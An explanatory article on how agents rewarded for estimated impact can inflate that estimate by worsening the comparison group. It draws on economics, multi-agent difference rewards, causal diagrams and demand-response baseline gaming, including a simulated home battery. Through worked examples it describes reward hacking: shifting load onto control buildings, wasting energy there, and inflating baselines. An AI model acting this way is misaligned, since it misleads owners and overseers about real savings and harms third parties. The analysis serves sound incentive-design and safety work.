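# How AI agents can inflate their estimated impact by manipulating the comparison group

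## What does it mean to reward an agent for its estimated impact?

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions to reach a goal. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and learns to favor actions that led to higher rewards. The designer can base the reward directly on an outcome, such as the energy a building uses or the share of patients who survive. The designer can instead base it on the agent's impact, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so the designer estimates it, usually from people, buildings or periods that the agent left alone.

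An agent rewarded for its estimated impact can increase its reward by doing more good. It can also do so by lowering the estimate of how well things would have gone without it. Statisticians, economists and machine-learning researchers have each studied parts of this problem, but mostly in people, firms or simple controllers, and rarely as a problem with AI agents.

An agent's *true impact* is the total difference its actions make to everyone and everything they affect, compared with not acting. The *baseline* is an estimate of what the outcome would have been if the agent had not acted. The *estimated impact*, which determines the reward, is the observed outcome minus the baseline.

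Some AI agents already train on rewards of this form. Moghaddasi (2026), in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, trained teams of eight simulated firefighting agents on a "difference reward". After each step, the simulator reran that step with the same random events but without one agent's firefighting, and the agent's reward was the extra burning that its work had prevented. Teams trained this way reached a burn score of 20.9%, against 26.6% for teams whose members shared one reward (the score reflects how long and how widely the fire burned, so lower is better). The baseline was exact for that one step because the simulator could rerun it, which isn't possible in a real hospital or office block.

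### Potential outcomes

Statisticians describe the missing information in terms of potential outcomes. Cinelli, Feller and colleagues (2025) set out the standard notation in *Challenges in Statistics*. Take any unit, which may be a person, a building or a day. Write Y(1) for its outcome if it receives the treatment and Y(0) for its outcome if it does not. The effect of the treatment on that unit is

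Y(1) − Y(0).

Only one of the two outcomes ever occurs. A patient who had the operation has no record of the same year without it. The statistician Paul Holland named this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and no amount of data on that one patient removes it. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) states that an evaluator therefore has to look at more than one unit. The *treated units* are those the agent is meant to act on. The *comparison group* consists of *controls*, the units whose outcomes supply the baseline. A control can be a different building, or the same building on a different day.

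In *From Data to Valves*, for example, Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026) describe an AI controller for the chilled-water valves of two hotels. Because a building "runs one control system at a time," they define a day's savings as the energy a statistical model predicts the building would have used under its ordinary controls, minus the metered energy. They fit the model only to days when the ordinary controls ran the building. Over 46 days held back from the fitting, its predicted total energy use was within 0.07% of the actual total. The controller has so far run only in shadow mode, logging recommendations that nobody carries out, so there are no savings to report yet.

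### Why subtract a baseline at all

The economist Bengt Holmström gave the classic answer for human workers, and it carries over to machines without much change. In the simplest model in Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, his Nobel lecture, measured performance is

x = e + ε,

where e is the worker's effort and ε is everything outside the worker's control, such as market conditions or errors of measurement. Pay that depends on x alone rewards luck along with effort. Now suppose other workers face the same ε. Their results reveal something about it, and subtracting them leaves a cleaner measure of e. Holmström's general rule is that an extra signal belongs in the contract if and only if it carries further information about what the agent did. A neighbor's sales figures pass that test even though the worker has no control over them. For an AI agent that learns from its reward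 the appeal is similar: with the weather subtracted, less of the reward's variation comes from causes that have nothing to do with its actions.

Raw outcomes are also a flawed basis for reward when the agent chooses whom to treat. *Operationalizing Counterfactual Metrics* (Wang, Bates and colleagues, 2023) analyzes this problem, with hospitals as the main case. In an invented example, patient A survives with probability 0.98 with surgery and 0.97 without it, while patient B survives with probability 0.70 with surgery and 0.40 without it. A hospital that wants the best average survival among the patients it treats will operate on A and turn B away, although surgery raises B's chance of survival by thirty times as much. Wang and colleagues show that the harm from such a metric has no upper limit in their model, because it can even reward the hospital for operating on people whom surgery makes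 worse.

Subtracting each patient's expected untreated outcome fixes most of this. B now scores 0.30 and A scores 0.01. But if the reward is the *average* effect per treated patient, the hospital will still turn A away, because treating both lowers the average from 0.30 to 0.155. Rewarding the *total* effect, which is 0.31 for the pair, removes that incentive. Wang and colleagues prove that, with a total-effect reward, the agent's best policy is also the best one for patients, as long as the designer has an unbiased estimate of the untreated outcomes and sees the same patient characteristics as the agent. The proof covers an agent that controls who gets treatment, but not one that can change the estimate.

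### An invented cooling example

Suppose an AI system manages the cooling in 50 of 100 similar buildings, all of which draw on one shared cooling plant. The other 50 keep their ordinary controls and serve as the comparison group. Without the AI system, each building uses 100 units of energy a day. The reward is the comparison group's average energy use minus the AI-managed buildings' average, which reverses the usual order of subtraction because lower use is better.

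In the honest case the system finds better valve settings, the rooms stay as comfortable as before, and use in the treated buildings falls to 94. The controls stay at 100. Then

estimated impact = 100 − 94 = 6 units per treated building,

true saving = 50 × 6 = 300 units a day.

The two figures agree (6 for each of 50 buildings is 300) because the controls used exactly what the treated buildings would have used without the AI system, and nothing changed for anyone else. Since the set of treated buildings is fixed, the agent has the same incentive whether the reward is the average or the total.

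### Four ways to estimate the baseline

The common estimators give different results during a hot spell. If the weather adds 10 units to every building's daily use, the controls now use 110 and the treated buildings 104, but the true saving is still 6 per building. T is the treated buildings' average use and C is the comparison group's, each measured either before or after the AI system started.

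The reward in the cooling example is a **difference in means**:

C(after) − T(after) = 110 − 104 = 6.

The estimate is correct if the two groups would have had the same average outcome without the agent. J-PAL, a research center that evaluates anti-poverty programs, warns in its guides to these methods that this condition is hard to meet when units select themselves into treatment. Random assignment is the usual way to meet it.

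A **before-and-after** comparison needs no other buildings, because the treated units' own past serves as the control:

T(before) − T(after) = 100 − 104 = −4.

The hot spell made a real saving look like a loss because the method assumes that only the agent changed between the two periods. Energy auditors call the method's result "raw savings", and *Validation of methods to estimate the uncertainty of buildings energy savings* (Gondian and Thiery, 2026) gives changing weather as the standard reason not to trust it.

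**Difference-in-differences** compares changes instead of levels. It subtracts the comparison group's change over time from the treated units' change, or the reverse when, as here, a fall is good:

[C(after) − C(before)] − [T(after) − T(before)] = 10 − 4 = 6.

The groups may start at different levels, but they must share a trend, meaning that without the agent both would have changed by the same amount on average. *Using causal diagrams to assess parallel trends in difference-in-differences studies* (2025) states this condition formally and adds that the coming treatment must not have already altered the "before" measurement. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, call the method arguably the most popular design for research without a randomized experiment.

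The last approach **predicts the baseline from covariates**, which are recorded characteristics of a unit, such as a patient's age or a day's outdoor temperature. An analyst fits a function f to data from units or days without the agent, then feeds it the covariates X of the treated period:

f(X) − T(after).

Gondian and Thiery describe a common form of f for buildings, in which energy use stays flat until the outdoor temperature passes a threshold and then rises with each further degree. In the cooling example, let f be 70 units plus 5 for every degree above 20 °C. An ordinary day at 26 °C gives 100, a hot one at 28 °C gives 110, and 110 − 104 is again 6. The method assumes that the old relation between covariates and energy use still holds. It also assumes, as J-PAL notes for regression in general, that the program has not changed the covariates themselves. The program would not change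 the outdoor temperature, but it might change a building's recorded occupancy.

Synthetic control, a related method, uses a weighted average of controls as its baseline, with the weights chosen so that the average matches the treated unit's past. Its weakness is that the match can fail later. *Synthetic Control with Weight Uncertainty* (2025) examines cases in which the relation between the treated unit and its controls shifts once treatment begins.

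Evaluators often combine several of these methods. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports live tests that DeepMind and the building-systems company Trane ran at a university and a mixed-use commercial building. Weather and the demand for cooling strongly affect energy use, so the researchers alternated the AI controller with Trane's ordinary one from day to day and compared only hours with similar temperature and load. They also discarded the two hours after each handover so that one controller's effects would not count toward the other's score. They found energy savings of 9% and 13% in tests of about three months each. The researchers made this comparison for their own evaluation. The AI controller's objective was to use less energy within its comfort and safety limits, and the ordinary controller's results did not count toward that objective.

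### When the agent has a stake in the comparison

Discarding those hours guarded against *interference*, an effect of the agent's actions on the outcomes of controls. Every estimator that uses controls requires interference to be absent or small. According to Cinelli and colleagues, this assumption comes from farm and medical trials, where it was usually reasonable because well-spaced plots of land do not affect one another, and neither do most patients. They find that interference is often the norm in social settings. Tutoring some pupils may help their classmates, and better listings for some rental properties may draw customers away from others.

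Interference in these examples is unintentional, since nobody tutors one child in order to hold back another. The estimators were developed in settings like these, where the people or plots under study had nothing to gain from breaking an assumption, and an analyst could treat each assumption as a fact to check. The literature does consider some strategic behavior. J-PAL's guide warns that someone may manipulate the cutoff in designs that use one to decide eligibility, and Holmström cautions that comparing colleagues with each other can damage cooperation or invite collusion. But a reward based on estimated impact gives the agent a constant interest in whether the assumptions hold.

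Goodhart's law holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) traces the law to Charles Goodhart's remarks on monetary policy and a later generalization by Marilyn Strathern. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) applies it to AI systems trained on a proxy for what their developers want, describing how strong optimization drives these systems toward cases where the proxy and the real aim diverge. Designers already guard against this when they reward measured outcomes. Ali and colleagues give their hotel controller no bonus for using less energy than a set target, because it could earn the bonus by keeping a valve shut and leaving guests too hot.

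The baseline offers a separate opening, and a line of algebra locates it. Let B be what the treated buildings would really have used without the AI system. The reward then splits into two parts:

C − T = (B − T) + (C − B).

The term B − T is the real saving in the treated buildings, and C − B is the error in the baseline. In the honest case C and B are both 100, so the error is zero, but a unit of error adds exactly as much to the agent's reward as a unit of saving. An agent can create or exploit such an error by harming the controls, by timing its actions for periods when the baseline is too high, or by altering the covariates used to predict the baseline.

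## Why can harming the comparison group pay better than helping?

The reward in the cooling example is the real saving in the treated buildings, B − T, plus the baseline error, C − B. Let a stand for everything the agent does in a day. B does not depend on a, because it is the outcome if the agent had never acted. The treated outcome T(a) does, and so does the control outcome C(a) if the agent's actions reach the controls. In an ordinary evaluation, the baseline error arises by chance from weather or sampling, but here the agent can raise its reward by increasing either the real saving or the baseline error.

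The true impact contains the same two terms, but it subtracts the controls' extra use instead of adding it. Assume that the controls, too, would have used B without the AI system. With 50 buildings in each group,

true saving = 50 × [B − T(a)] − 50 × [C(a) − B].

In the invented example, the agent can exploit that difference through the shared cooling plant. Suppose it times the treated buildings' valves so that those buildings take the coldest water, and the controls' pumps and fans run longer to compensate. If this moves 5 units of load a day from each treated building to a control, each treated building uses 95 units and each control uses 105. The estimated impact is then 10, compared with 6 for the real improvement of better valve settings. The true saving is zero, because the 100 buildings together use as much as before.

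| What the agent does | Treated average | Control average | Estimated impact | True saving per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Finds better valve settings | 94 | 100 | 6 | 300 |
| Shifts load to the controls | 95 | 105 | 10 | 0 |
| Wastes energy in the controls | 100 | 107 | 7 | −350 |
| Wastes energy in both groups | 102 | 109 | 7 | −550 |
| Finds better settings and shifts load | 89 | 105 | 16 | 300 |

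Each unit of load the agent shifts counts twice toward its estimated impact, once when it leaves a treated building and again when it arrives in a control. Waste in the controls counts only once, but it still raises the estimate more than the honest improvement does when it exceeds 6 units per building. The agent can even raise its estimated impact while making its own buildings worse. VoxEU's *Relative performance evaluation, sabotage, and collusion* describes the same temptation among executives whose pay depends on how they compare with other firms, and says they may hurt those firms even when doing so significantly worsens their own absolute performance.

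An agent that can both improve the valves and shift load will do both. The owner then saves 300 units a day but believes the savings are 800. Real savings are also limited, because engineers run out of improvements long before a building's use reaches zero. Waste in the control buildings has no comparable limit, so the highest rewards are likely to come mostly from raising those buildings' use.

### How much one damaged control is worth

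The controls' average is their total divided by their number, n. If the agent adds d units to the use of a single control, the average rises by

d/n,

and so does the estimated impact. Damage of 10 units adds 0.2 to the estimate when there are 50 controls, 2 when there are 5, and the full 10 when there is only one. Small comparison groups are therefore the cheapest to attack.

A saving of d in one of m treated buildings raises the estimate by d/m. An equal harm to one of n control buildings raises it by d/n, which is m/n times as much. With 50 treated buildings and 5 controls, harming a control therefore raises the estimate ten times as much as helping a treated building. When the groups are the same size, the two effects are equal, and harming a control is more effective only where it is easier to do.

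Harm may also cost the agent something. It may take time away from honest work, or the designer may have attached a penalty to it. Let k(d) be that cost in units of reward. Damaging one control is worthwhile if

d/n > k(d).

If every unit of damage costs 0.05, for instance, the agent gains from harm whenever there are fewer than 20 controls. The result changes if each further unit of damage to the same control costs more than the last. Suppose the cost of doing d units of damage to one control is k(d) = 0.005d². The agent then does best by doing 10 units of damage to each control when there are 10 controls, and 2 units to each when there are 50. With this cost function, the larger group reduces the inflation of the estimate from 10 to 2, but the total damage is 100 units in both cases.

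Changing how the shared plant distributes its water could add d to every control at once, which would raise the average by d however many controls there are. Synthetic control weights some controls more heavily than others. Damage d to a control with weight w raises the baseline by w × d, so the most heavily weighted control is the most rewarding target. Difference-in-differences doesn't prevent this kind of manipulation either, because the controls' earlier average is already on record. If an agent adds d to one of n controls, the full d/n increase in the average passes into the estimate.

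### Workers who compete with one another

People face the same incentive when their pay depends on relative performance. Gibbons and Murphy (1989) explain in *Relative Performance Evaluation for Chief Executive Officers* that such pay gives workers reasons to sabotage co-workers, collude with them in shirking, and apply for jobs where the co-workers are inept. For an AI agent, the equivalent of choosing inept co-workers would be steering the evaluation toward a weak comparison group.

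Lazear (1989) noted in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* that personnel managers often favor fairly equal pay because they think it keeps the peace, although it may disappoint the best workers. He showed that when rewards depend on how workers compare with each other, narrowing the pay differences reduces uncooperative behavior that harms the firm, and that some narrowing is efficient. He defined sabotage as any costly action by one worker that lowers another's output.

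Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015), in *Sabotage in Contests*, give a general version of the model. Several workers compete for one promotion. Each chooses an amount of productive effort, e, and an amount of sabotage, s, and expects to receive

w + p(e, s) × Δw − c(e, s).

Here w is the pay of those who lose, Δw is the extra value of winning, p is the worker's chance of winning given what everyone does, and c is the cost of the worker's own effort and sabotage. A worker who sabotages at all keeps going until one more unit brings in only as much as it costs:

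(∂p/∂s) × Δw = ∂c/∂s.

The left side is the gain in the chance of winning multiplied by the prize, and it corresponds to d/n in the cooling example. Shrinking Δw reduces sabotage, but it also reduces productive effort, because the same prize motivates both. Chowdhury and Gürtler cite economists who therefore advise against holding a contest where sabotage is a serious threat. Experiments and sports data mostly support the prediction that people sabotage more for bigger prizes.

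Suppose an AI agent's reward is β times its estimated impact, minus a separate penalty for detected harm. Lowering β makes harm less attractive, much as a smaller prize does for workers, because the agent gains less from harm while the penalty stays the same. Without the penalty, lowering β doesn't change the agent's choices, because it shrinks the value of every option in proportion and leaves their ranking the same.

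People and AI agents also face different deterrents to sabotage. Chowdhury and Gürtler list the effort it takes, the difficulty of hiding it, the punishment if it is discovered and, for some people, psychological discomfort. An agent that learns only from its reward faces none of these unless its designer builds them in, though training may have given it some other reason to hold back.

The best target for sabotage also depends on how performance is judged. In a contest with one winner, the most dangerous rival is usually the ablest, and in most of the models and experiments that Chowdhury and Gürtler review, the ablest contestants suffer the most sabotage. When the baseline is a plain average of n controls, lowering any control's outcome by one unit lowers the baseline by 1/n, so the best target is whichever control the agent can harm most easily.

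Contestants generally sabotage less when there are more of them, because hurting one rival helps a worker beat only that rival, while working harder helps against all of them. Chowdhury and Gürtler note an exception in a laboratory experiment where, as with the shared cooling plant, sabotage lowered every opponent's output at once. In that experiment, the number of contestants made no difference to the amount of sabotage.

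### Subtracting a term the agent cannot change

Researchers who build systems out of many learning agents also subtract baselines, and they have worked out when doing so is safe. In Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari's *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, each agent controls one part of a larger problem. Call the agents' joint move z, and let G(z) be the performance of the whole system. Agent i controls its own part of the move, and z₋ᵢ stands for everyone else's. A *difference reward* for agent i has the form

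U(z) = G(z) − D(z₋ᵢ),

where D can be any function that ignores agent i's own move. Suppose agent i changes its move, which turns z into z′, while the others keep theirs. Then

U(z′) − U(z) = [G(z′) − D(z₋ᵢ)] − [G(z) − D(z₋ᵢ)] = G(z′) − G(z).

D cancels out, so whatever raises the agent's reward raises G by the same amount. Wolpert and colleagues call such a reward "factored", meaning aligned with G.

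The proof does not require D to be accurate. In the cooling example, suppose the reward is 130 minus the average use of all 100 buildings, where 130 is far too high an estimate of use without the AI system. The reward is then 33 for better valve settings, 30 for doing nothing or shifting load, and 26.5 for wasting 7 units in each control. The true savings are 300, zero and −350, which puts the actions in the same order. A badly biased baseline that the agent cannot influence is therefore safer for choosing among actions than an accurate one that it can influence.

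The proof requires G to include everyone the agent affects. If the reward were 130 minus the *treated* buildings' average, waste in the other buildings would earn the agent nothing extra, but moving 7 units of load onto each of them would earn it 37, more than the 36 for better valve settings. Fixing the baseline removes the reward for harming controls, but not the reward for shifting a burden to someone outside the measured group.

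Designers could avoid D by rewarding every agent with G. That reward is also aligned, but each agent then has trouble telling its own contribution from everyone else's. Wolpert and colleagues tested both kinds of reward on a packing problem with 20 items, each controlled by one agent, where the aim was to use as few bins as possible. For D, they used the system's performance with the agent's own move set to a fixed value. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* calls the resulting reward the "wonderful life utility" because it resembles asking how the world would have fared if the agent had never existed. With that reward, 72% of runs ended within one bin of the best packing, compared with none under the shared reward.

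The proof fails once D depends on the agent's own move. The change in reward becomes

U(z′) − U(z) = [G(z′) − G(z)] − [D(z′) − D(z)],

and the agent gains from any action that lowers D by more than it lowers G. The cooling reward has this flaw. Let G be minus the total energy use of all 100 buildings, or −(50T + 50C). Multiplying the reward by the 50 treated buildings gives

50 × (C − T) = G + 100C.

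The subtracted term D is therefore −100C, so the agent lowers D whenever it raises the controls' use. Shifting load leaves G unchanged and raises C by 5, so the right side grows by 500, or 10 per treated building.

The requirement is stricter when an action's effects spread over time. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) defines the subtracted term by holding fixed every part of the system that the agent's move affects, now or later. The baseline for the simulated wildfire teams met this requirement for a single step, but the guarantee is weaker over many steps because each rerun starts from a fire that the agent's earlier moves helped shape.

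Wang and colleagues' proof in favor of total-effect rewards likewise assumes that treating one patient does not affect another. They also warn that a hospital might influence the estimate of untreated outcomes if the regulator bases it on the hospital's own untreated patients. The hospital could do this without harming anyone, by choosing which patients to treat. Suppose two groups of patients look the same in the regulator's records, but the hospital can see that patients in one group have an 80% chance of surviving untreated and those in the other have a 40% chance. If it gives the healthier group a useless treatment and leaves the other group untreated, the estimated impact is 0.40 extra survivors per treated patient, while the true impact is zero.

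Controls are useful because they face the same weather, prices and demand as the treated units. Often this is because they share a plant, a market or staff with the treated units, which also gives an agent ways to affect the controls. Using a fixed figure such as 130 as the comparison prevents this, but then the weather affects the reward again.

Auction theory relies on the same condition. Under the Groves mechanism, each participant's payoff equals the total value to everyone minus a term that the participant's own bid cannot change. In the simplest case, the highest bidder wins an auction but pays the second-highest bid. If two bidders value a painting at 10 and 7, the first wins, pays 7 and keeps 3, which is also the difference her presence makes to the total value (10 with her, 7 without). She cannot lower the price by misstating her own value, but if she could persuade her rival to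 bid 4, she would keep 6 without creating any more value, just as an agent gains by worsening the outcomes of its controls.

Wolpert and colleagues describe one of their rewards as essentially the Groves mechanism. It rewards an agent for its contribution compared with making no choice. Another reward used a less natural baseline, in which the agent was treated as having chosen every option. In a simulation of 100 people choosing music formats, this second reward led to improvement more than a hundred times as fast as the first. Both rewards were aligned with G, so the baseline affected how quickly the agents learned but not what they had reason to do.

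### The path from the agent's decision to its reward

Algebra of this kind needs a formula for the reward, but a diagram can often reveal the problem earlier, while the system is still being designed. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) use causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects and special symbols mark the agent's decision and its reward. They say an agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable X if, under every optimal policy, it could change its expected reward by choosing its influence on X separately from its decision's other effects. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive if and only if a chain of arrows leads from the decision to X and from X to the reward.

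The diagram for the cooling example has two such chains:

valve settings → treated buildings' use → reward

valve settings → shared plant → controls' use → baseline → reward

The designer wanted the chain through the treated buildings, but also created one through the controls by using them to compute the baseline. Randomizing which buildings get the AI system removes any arrow into that choice, which makes the groups comparable at the start. But it leaves the arrow from the shared plant to the controls in place, so the second chain remains.

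The agent has an incentive to control a variable only if its valve settings affect that variable and the variable affects the reward. Outdoor temperature affects the reward, but the valve settings don't affect it, so the agent has no incentive to control it. The agent can affect a building next door that draws on the same plant but isn't in the study, but that building's energy use doesn't affect the reward. The agent may still harm that building as a side effect, though it gains nothing from the harm, whereas harming a control raises its reward directly.

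Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. Posts change users' opinions, and opinions affect clicks, so the system has an incentive to influence opinions, perhaps by making users more emotional and therefore easier to predict. They propose instead rewarding the clicks that a separately trained model of the user's original preferences would predict, so that changing the user's opinions no longer affects the reward. They add that the model must predict what the user would click if earlier posts had not influenced them. A prediction that replaces the control group as a baseline must likewise exclude the effects of the agent's earlier actions.

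Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that such diagrams require the designer to know the causal relationships and cannot rank incentives by strength. The diagram is the same for 5 controls as for 5,000, but the d/n formula shows that one damaged building matters a thousand times as much in the smaller group.

### What kind of Goodhart failure this is

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimizing a measure breaks its connection to the goal:

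- *Regressional* failure comes from selecting on noise along with the goal. A company that tests 20 AI controllers and keeps the one with the highest estimated impact will partly be choosing the one with the unluckiest controls.
- *Extremal* failure occurs when optimization leads into conditions where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds.
- *Causal* failure occurs when the designer's own intervention changes that relationship.
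- *Adversarial* failure requires another agent, whose goals differ from the designer's and whose actions break the relationship.

Harming the controls is adversarial in this sense, and it fits the subtype that Manheim and Garrabrant call the normal cobra effect. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and some people bred cobras to collect it. In a normal cobra effect, a regulator ties an agent's reward to a measure, and the agent changes another cause of the measure that the regulator had not observed or had treated as constant. Here that cause is the controls' outcomes, which the designer expected to respond to the weather and not to the agent. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a non-causal cobra effect, in which the agent changes no hidden cause but makes a regressional or extremal failure worse through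 what it selects. Acting only on days when the baseline happens to be too high would be an example.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes a measure M that equals the goal G plus an error ξ, the same form as the decomposition at the start of this section. If the error follows a normal distribution, optimizing M becomes less useful but does little harm. If very large errors are common enough compared with very large values of the goal, a higher score goes with a *worse* result among the highest values of M. The building example suggests this more dangerous case, because waste in the control buildings has no ceiling while the treated buildings have little left to save. The parallel is loose, because ξ is a random draw in that model, while an agent may deliberately set the error in its baseline. The goal and the error may also move together, as they do when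 load shifts. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends the analysis by dropping the assumption that the two are independent.

An agent can have an incentive to manipulate its comparison group without planning to cheat. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) separates intention, which concerns why an agent chose its policy, from instrumental control incentives, which concern whether the best policies would benefit from control over a variable. The cooling agent has the incentive even if it does not know that the comparison group exists. A capable agent might also work out which buildings form its baseline and plan accordingly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) called such active manipulation of the measure "adversarial", judged the models of its day too weak for it, and expected this limitation to be temporary.

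An agent can learn to harm the comparison group through ordinary trial and error. A simple controller tries many valve schedules, some of which happen to leave the control buildings short of cold water. On those days its reward is 10 instead of 6, so reinforcement learning makes those schedules more frequent. The controller can learn this without representing a control, a baseline or a deception. It learns more readily when the gain is easy to detect. Adding 5 units to one control out of 50 changes the reward by 0.1, which daily variation could easily hide. Trial and error is therefore more likely to find actions that affect many controls at once, or the members of a very small comparison group.

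## What happens when an agent can worsen the outcomes it is compared with?

Electricity markets offer the most direct evidence, although the agents in them are people, firms and simple controllers. When power is scarce, a grid operator can ask customers to use less and pay them for the reduction, which the industry calls *demand response*. Days with such a request are *event days*, and all others are ordinary days. A meter records what a customer uses on an event day, and the operator uses that customer's recent ordinary days to estimate what they would have used without the request. The event days are therefore the treated units and the ordinary days are the comparison group, and the customer controls energy use on both.

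### Paying customers for using less than before

As in the cooling example, let T be the customer's use on the event day and C the baseline. A typical program pays

r × max(C − T, 0),

where r is the rebate for each kilowatt-hour (kWh). If B is what the customer would have used that day without the program, the measured reduction C − T is again the real reduction, B − T, plus the baseline error, C − B.

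Many operators calculate C by a "highest X of the last Y days" rule. They take the Y most recent ordinary days, keep the X with the highest use in the relevant hours, and average that use. *Analysis and Evaluation of Baseline Manipulation in Demand Response Programs* (Wang and Tang, 2020) lists the versions in use for weekday events. PJM, which runs the grid in a large part of the eastern United States, used the highest four of the last five days. New York's operator used the highest five of the last ten, and California's used all of the last ten.

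Suppose a household used 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 kWh in the relevant hours of its last five ordinary days. PJM's rule sets the baseline at the average of the highest four, which is 10.5 kWh. If the household uses 9 kWh on the event day, the operator pays it for a reduction of 1.5 kWh.

Suppose the household had wasted an extra 4 kWh on its highest day, using 16 instead of 12. The baseline becomes 11.5 and the operator pays for a reduction of 2.5, although the event day is unchanged. This is the d/n result again, with the four counted days as the controls. Wasting the same 4 kWh on the lowest day would have raised the baseline by only 0.75, because that day was not originally one of the four counted.

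Baseline errors also arise when nobody is trying to create them. In *Eliciting Private User Information for Residential Demand Response*, Zhou, Balandat and colleagues (2017) call the term C − B a "virtual reduction". They simulated a demand response market using California households' consumption data and the state's ten-day baseline. Companies that bundle and sell customers' reductions were paid for reductions that never happened, and a more accurate baseline made those payments smaller. The simulated customers did nothing to inflate their baselines, but a customer who understands the payment rule can deliberately add to the error.

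### What a payoff-maximizing customer does

Wang and Tang model the customer's problem as a Markov decision process, a series of choices in which each choice affects the situation the next one starts from. Each day the customer knows how much electricity it used on the last Y ordinary days, whether it is an event day, and how much electricity is worth to it that day. It then chooses how much to use, up to a physical maximum. Its payoff for the day is the electricity's value to it minus the bill, plus the rebate on event days. The customer knows how likely future events are, but not when they will come, and it tries to maximize its expected total payoff over the season.

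Without the program, the customer would use electricity until one more unit was worth only what it cost. Call this its natural use. Wang and Tang prove that a customer who maximizes its payoff will choose

use on event days ≤ natural use ≤ use on ordinary days.

On an event day, the program only rewards the customer for using less, because usage that day does not enter any future baseline. Usage on an ordinary day does enter the baseline, and a higher baseline can increase later rebates but never reduces them, so on those days the program only rewards the customer for using more.

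The theorem gives the direction of the distortion but not its size, which a simple calculation can approximate. Suppose the baseline is the average of all the last Y ordinary days, and an average of m event days fall between one ordinary day and the next. An extra unit used on an ordinary day raises the baseline by 1/Y. It keeps doing so until Y more ordinary days have passed, and about m × Y event days fall in that time. If the customer stays below the baseline on those event days, the extra unit earns

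r × (1/Y) × (m × Y) = r × m.

Y cancels out because averaging over more days makes each day count for less, but for longer. In the cooling example, by contrast, a larger comparison group did reduce the agent's gain from one damaged control.

In Wang and Tang's simulation, an event follows an ordinary day with probability 0.2 and another event day with probability 0.4, which makes m one third. With a rebate of 12 cents, equal to the retail price, an extra unit on an ordinary day earns about 4 cents in later rebates. That is too little to justify wasting a unit, which costs 12 cents, but the first units above natural use are worth almost their price to the customer, so the later rebates make them worth buying. The customer keeps adding units until the next one is worth 4 cents less than its price.

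Wasting electricity can become profitable when fewer days count toward the comparison. If the operator keeps only the highest X of Y days, an extra unit used on a day that stays among those X earns up to Y/X times as much as it would if all Y days counted. When only the highest of seven days counts, an extra unit that day can earn 28 cents and costs 12, so running a heater in an empty room is profitable.

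Wang and Tang tested their model with one household's recorded use at 9 a.m. on 93 weekdays in peak seasons, adding random variation to create 100 versions of the record. They solved for the best policy and measured how far it raised the baseline above its level without a program. Higher rebates inflated the baseline more. With a seven-day window, inflation was lowest when six or all seven days counted, and it almost disappeared when all seven counted and the rebate was half the retail price. When every day in the window counted, changing the window's length between three and seven days made almost no difference, as expected from the cancellation of Y.

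They also found that a customer may respond to an event only if its baseline is high enough. Below a certain threshold, the rebate for the small measured reduction isn't worth the lost comfort, so the customer forgoes it and uses its natural amount. Inflating the baseline can therefore lead to some real reductions on event days as well as imaginary ones.

The incentive is even stronger when a customer knows which day will set the baseline for an event. Each unit it wastes that day costs the retail price and earns the full rebate. Vuelvas, Ruiz and Gruosso (2018), in *Limiting gaming opportunities on incentive-based demand response programs*, note that if the rebate is higher than the price, the customer does best by using as much electricity as it physically can while the operator is setting its baseline.

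These models assume that the customer knows the rule, estimates the chance of future events and plans for the whole season. Few households would do all that for a few cents, but a computer that already controls a battery could do the planning for them.

### A home battery that raises its own baseline

*Model Predictive Control-Based Battery Scheduling and Incentives to Manipulate Demand Response Baselines* (Ellman and Xiao, 2019) simulated a house in Honolulu with rooftop solar panels and two large home batteries. The household bought electricity at 29 cents per kWh and sold its surplus at 10.8 cents. It also belonged to a demand response program modeled on a real one in Hawaii. Events ran from 5 p.m. to 9 p.m., and the baseline was the household's average use in those hours on recent ordinary days. Each month the program paid a fixed rate for every kilowatt (kW) that the household's average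 use during events fell below the baseline.

An automated controller decided when to charge and discharge the battery. Its only objective was to minimize the household's net cost (the electricity bill minus income from exports and demand response). It had no advance information about which days would be event days, and an exact plan for every possible sequence of event days over a year would have required more than 10¹¹¹ decision variables. Ellman and Xiao therefore used *model predictive control*. Each day the controller planned the next 35 days under a sample of possible event schedules, then carried out only the first day of the plan. In week-long tests short enough to solve exactly, this method came within about 3% of the lowest possible cost.

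To find out how much of the reduction was real, they also simulated the household without demand response payments. In that simulation, the battery stored surplus solar power and ran the house on it in the evening, so the household drew only about 0.1 kW from the grid between 5 p.m. and 9 p.m. on both kinds of day. The average loads over the year were as follows, where negative numbers mean the house exported power.

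| Monthly payment per kW | Baseline load (kW) | Event-day load (kW) | Apparent reduction (kW) | Share due to baseline inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | – |
| $2 | 1.1 | −0.4 | 1.5 | 66% |
| $10 | 4.8 | −1.7 | 6.4 | 73% |

At $2 the program measured a reduction of 1.1 − (−0.4) = 1.5 kW. But without payments the baseline would have been 0.1 kW, so 1.0 kW of the apparent reduction (66%, calculated before rounding) came from higher use on ordinary evenings. The household's real reduction during events was only about 0.5 kW. Raising the payment to $10 increased the real reduction to 1.8 kW, but also the baseline inflation to 4.7 kW.

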